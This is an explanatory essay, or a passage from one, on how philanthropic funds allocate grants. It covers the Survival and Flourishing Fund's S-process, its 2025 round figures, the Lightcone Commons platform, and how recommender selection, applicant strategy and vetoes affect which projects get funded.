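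The successor got a new name because the old fund's record was, in the announcement's words, "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the charity evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it when making recommendations to donors, but it doesn't extend that conclusion to the successor, partly because the managers are different. Both sources attribute the fund's quality to the people who gave the scores rather than to the rule for averaging them, which makes it more important to know how many of those people's judgments went into a typical decision.

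In the 2020 session, a manager asked whether the fund should follow the consensus or support anything that at least one manager was excited about, and suggested looking back at grants on which managers' scores had varied widely. The old scores could still help answer that question, since several years of grants would now be old enough to judge. But if later scorers had read the investigator's verdict first, the records will understate how much the managers disagreed. In the example, the scores of 4, 2, 2 and 1 would appear in the database as 4, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.2, and someone searching for divisive grants might overlook that one.

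## Allocating grants without a group verdict

An application that one evaluator loves and the rest dislike usually fails when a fund averages scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives such applications a better chance. In its S-process, evaluators discuss applications and may change one another's minds, but they don't have to agree, because each evaluator's own valuations then determine where part of the money goes.

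### From first valuations to a lock

The fund calls its evaluators recommenders. The 2021 round had six, including Zvi Mowshowitz, and their recommendations directed $9.6 million. Tallinn had looked for people with varied perspectives, mixed newcomers with veterans, and chosen partly at random.

The recommenders first met to go over the rules, vote on conflicts of interest and see who wanted to investigate which applicants. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't fund it or otherwise join the discussion.

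Each recommender then estimated how much good various sums would do if given to each applicant. She entered into the software the value of the applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those two points. Suppose a recommender values a project's first dollar at 9 and thinks the project can use at most $90,000. If the value falls in a straight line, the next dollar is worth only 4 to her once the project has $50,000. At that point she would rather fund any project whose next dollar she values above 4. The list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.

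Over the following weeks, recommenders talked to applicants and kept revising their curves. The software highlighted disagreements, and the recommenders voted on which to discuss in two more meetings and an optional extra one. Late in the last meeting, the organizers locked the curves.

A program then simulated the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, it gave $1,000 of one recommender's budget to the applicant for whom she valued an additional dollar most. The funders set each recommender's budget. In 2021, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money the recommenders returned.

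This resembles estimate-talk-estimate, except that nobody averages the second estimates. A recommender who still disagrees after the discussion can fund the project she believes in, so she has less reason to hide her view. She still has some reason to please the funder, who can shrink her budget or not invite her back. Her first curves are blind only if the software hides everyone else's until she has saved her own.

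### Three recommenders and two projects

Suppose three recommenders have $50,000 each, and projects X and Y could each use $150,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the value of a dollar doesn't fall as a project receives more.

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Where the $50,000 goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First recommender | 9 | 4 | X |
| Second recommender | 0 | 4 | Y |
| Third recommender | 0 | 4 | Y |
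| Average | 3 | 4 | |

A fund that ranked the projects by their average value would give Y the whole $150,000. With turn-taking, Y gets $100,000 and X gets $50,000, although two of the three recommenders think X is worthless.

Turn-taking also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the first recommender wrote 15 for X instead of 9, X's average would rise to 5, and a fund that used averages would give X everything. In the S-process, her 15 would change nothing because the program compares her values only with one another. This is useful because recommenders use the numbers differently. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates of impact would differ between applicants by factors of ten or more, but in 2021 everyone's numbers amounted to little more than a ranking.

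However, a recommender can gain by understating how much she likes a popular project. Suppose now that Y can use only $100,000, that the first recommender values Y at 10 and X at 9, and that the other two still want to fund only Y. If she is honest, all three split the cost of Y equally, and she has about $16,700 left for X. If she pretends to prefer X, the others pay for all of Y and X gets $50,000.

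Mowshowitz saw many such opportunities in 2021, because whoever funded a popular applicant first had less left for their other choices. He believed he and his colleagues had mostly resisted them. The process therefore depends on goodwill, and on a funder who notices when people's stated values don't match what they say in meetings.

### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how the method works in a real grant round. Six of the twelve recommenders served in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. Recommenders could fund applicants from outside their own track, and often did. Together they recommended $34.33 million, above the $10–20 million the fund had expected.

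That total includes $3.58 million from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth participant. Its curves averaged everyone's, weighted so that each person had equal influence. In the example above, it would have funded Y but not X. The table shows where the money came from for four of the applicants.

| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
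| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| All applicants | $14.97 million | $13.99 million | $1.8 million | $3.58 million | $34.33 million |

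One track accounted for 97% of the money recommended for MIRI. FAR AI got almost three-quarters of its money from the averaged curves, probably because many recommenders liked it moderately and few put it first. Of the 88 applications listed, 30 received money from only one of the four sources. Those 30 received about $4.5 million, or 13% of the total. The averaged curves funded just 31 applicants.

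The amounts are a poor guide to how much each group liked an applicant, because the groups' budgets were so unequal. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks each had three recommenders, but the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times as much money. Unequal budgets can't explain all the differences, though. The Freedom Track gave 11% of its money to MIRI, and the same share of the Synthetic Mean's budget would have been about $400,000.

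A zero doesn't show that recommenders thought an applicant was worthless, either. Once the Freedom Track had promised MIRI more than $1.5 million, the next dollar may have looked more useful elsewhere, even to people who admired MIRI's work. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the six Main Track recommenders. If the conflict rule from 2021 still applied, he couldn't fund his own organization, which may have lowered the Main Track's figure for MIRI.

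MIRI also wasn't guaranteed the full $1,607,000, because $1,392,000 of it was a matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if other donors also gave. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise.

Tallinn had great influence over the result, even though he didn't rank every applicant himself. The recommenders didn't have to reach a group verdict on the applicants, but he had to judge the recommenders by drawing curves for them, much as they did for applicants. He could also adjust the final amounts. The Freedom Track ended up with three and a half times the maximum the fund had expected to give it.

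### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, a recommender alongside Mowshowitz in 2021, has turned the S-process into a platform for many funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, had offered about $5 million.

Each evaluator writes a funding order showing which project she would fund first, when she would start funding a second as well, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can write their own orders, which can include evaluators as well as projects. For example, a funder might follow Alice's order until her next recommendation seems no better than Bob's first, and then divide the money between their orders.

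When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first pays about $66,700 and the second about $83,300. If either changes her budget, the software can recalculate every grant immediately.

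Evaluators choose who can read their written evaluations, from nobody to everyone on the platform except applicants. Habryka encourages them to be open, because funders are more likely to trust evaluators whose reasoning they can read, and because other evaluators can criticize that reasoning. By default, all funders and evaluators can see funding orders. This openness helps people find mistakes, but, as with the curves, an evaluator's first funding order is blind only if she saves it before seeing anyone else's.

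Staff ratings are a more immediate threat to independence. A screening team reads each application as it arrives and gives it several ratings of one to five stars, which evaluators see before they have formed a view. In the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, experts changed their scores after seeing invented ones from strangers. Evaluators here see real ratings from the people who run the platform. One reader of the announcement asked whether the ratings would steer money towards what the staff happened to like. Staff could easily avoid influencing evaluators by using the ratings to sort the queue and showing them to each evaluator only after she had ranked the project.

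Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so they would share about $400,000 if they directed an entire $20 million round. This rewards them for winning funders' trust, which gives them a reason to explain themselves but also to share the funders' opinions. They don't have to attend meetings or read every application, so someone who knows only biosecurity can leave everything else out of her order.

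Lightcone Commons says on its website that the first round's grants are decided, and it has published a report on them. The number of projects that only one evaluator funded, and a comparison of the evaluators' first and last funding orders, would help show whether they used their freedom to disagree. The final grants alone can't show how much the evaluators influenced one another.

The older fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has also continued, and planned to distribute $20–40 million for 2026. It expected to announce recommendations for its main round in September, and for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement by the end of November.

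### Recommenders from one circle

Letting people disagree achieves less if the funder picks people who already think alike. In 2021, most of the money went to organizations that described themselves as part of effective altruism. Mowshowitz, who doesn't consider himself an effective altruist, pointed out that the fund had no formal link to the movement but thought reputations and relationships within it had shaped many of the decisions.

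Some recommenders in later rounds came from the same community. Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with rationalists, announced in *Open Thread 428* (2026) that he would help evaluate that year's grants, and described the fund as "EA-aligned". In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Shapira urged readers to apply and said he was one of the six Main Track recommenders. Such announcements may attract applicants from outside the usual organizations, but they don't change who evaluates the applications.

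A second platform doesn't necessarily add independent judgments. Habryka named seven evaluators for his first round, and at least three of them, Mowshowitz, Soares and Habryka himself, had been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another, Caleb Parikh, runs the ARM Fund and heads the Long-Term Future Fund. An applicant whom both platforms reject may therefore have failed to convince many of the same people, or their friends, and a turn-taking rule can't make their judgments independent.

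The separate tracks are a partial answer. The Fairness Track's recommenders included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman, who study the ethics and social effects of AI. The track funded three applicants whom neither the other tracks nor the Synthetic Mean did, so people with different backgrounds did find different projects. But it directed only 5% of the money, less than the fund had planned, so including these recommenders changed the list of grants more than where most of the money went.

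Funders who join Lightcone Commons can bring their own evaluators, including anonymous ones. This may be a better remedy, because a funder from another field could bring someone nobody else on the platform knows. But at the launch, Habryka personally chose all the other evaluators, and most funders would probably find it easier to pick from his list.

### Writing applications for insiders

Applicants who know how evaluators work can exploit that knowledge. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz advised applicants to ask for a lot of money, to describe their work in terms that fitted familiar causes, and to get to know insiders without becoming so close that the insiders had to recuse themselves. He thought these habits led to larger grants without improving the projects.

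A project can get more money by asking for more, because a recommender's curve can depend on how much the project says it can use. Suppose a recommender thinks two projects are equally good. She values the first dollar to each at 10, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at the amount the project says it can use. She stops funding a project when the next dollar is worth less than 5. If one project says it can use $200,000 and the other says $400,000, the first gets $100,000 and the second gets $200,000. She could adjust the curves to allow for this, but Mowshowitz thought that he and the others hadn't come close to correcting for it fully.

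Reputation matters most when recommenders are short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours in the 2024 and 2025 rounds but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". In 2021, usually only one recommender, if any, had investigated an applicant, so six separate curves could depend on one person's phone call or on what everyone remembered from an earlier round.

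The pressure had grown by 2026, according to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a complaint by one of that year's Main Track recommenders. The fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work on about 200 applications, or nine minutes each. He believes he read none of them in full, and says recommenders often worked from AI-written summaries. If several recommenders read the same summary, they all miss whatever it left out.

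He also doubted that the curves always reflected what people thought. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them only after he objected. A commenter who thought he might be that colleague said the limit had made more sense in context, but he agreed with the rest of the complaint. Without a conversation, the program would have used the limit as if it were a considered judgment.

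Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund, replied that recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50, and that they had divided up the closer investigations. It also defended the long application form, which it thinks discourages careless applications. That concern is reasonable when applications have risen from about 120 to 200 in a year, but a long form also favours organizations with experienced fundraisers.

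An applicant usually has to satisfy an insider before the recommenders see the application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have received a speculation grant, a quick award from someone Tallinn or an adviser trusts. Recommenders can add other applications, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Lightcone Commons has dropped this requirement and shortened the application to four required sections. Both changes should help outsiders, unless busy evaluators use the staff's star ratings as a filter instead.

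Despite his complaints, the 2026 recommender guessed that the fund's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. He also credited the S-process with keeping power with the funder, whereas an ordinary foundation would delegate it to staff. He objected mainly to the software, the training and the choice of recommenders, all of which the fund could change without giving up turn-taking.

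### Projects that most evaluators think harmful

In the example, the second and third recommenders valued X at 0. Suppose they think X would speed up dangerous research, and would give it −20 if they could. The average would then be about −10, and a fund that used averages would reject X. In the S-process as it worked in 2021, X would still get its $50,000 unless the others talked the first recommender out of it or, in an extreme case, issued an ultimatum. Mowshowitz believed they would have issued one if a particular applicant had been about to get money, but he didn't know whether it would have worked.

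Mowshowitz connected this to the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each act alone, the one who most overrates an action is the most likely to take it. Adding independent judges makes their average judgment more reliable, but it also raises the chance that at least one of them will fund a harmful project. Suppose six recommenders each have a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 47%, and with twelve recommenders it rises to 72%.

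A veto would reverse the problem. If each of the six has a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, at least one would block it 47% of the time. Unusual projects would suffer most, and they are the main reason for having the S-process. Habryka allows no vetoes on his platform because he wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share the cost of the projects they all support, and to criticize one another's other choices without controlling them.

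At first, any of the 2021 recommenders could keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant would still get the money. They unanimously gave up this weak veto because declining to use it would have looked like an endorsement.

Persuasion prevented some grants instead. In 2021, several applicants whom someone had wanted to fund received no money after others argued that they would do harm. This shows that recommenders listened to one another, but turn-taking doesn't fully protect a minority view. A recommender may still drop a good project because her colleagues are uncomfortable with it. The funder is another safeguard, since he can give less money to a recommender whose choices alarm him. By 2025 he could also adjust individual grants at the end.

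Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. The enthusiast could still fund X, but she would first learn that two colleagues thought it harmful and could ask them why. If the software revealed these values only after everyone had entered their own, the warnings would also be independent of one another. He would have let each recommender decide how much weight to give the others' concerns, and wanted them to distinguish between being convinced by an objection and deferring to the person who raised it.
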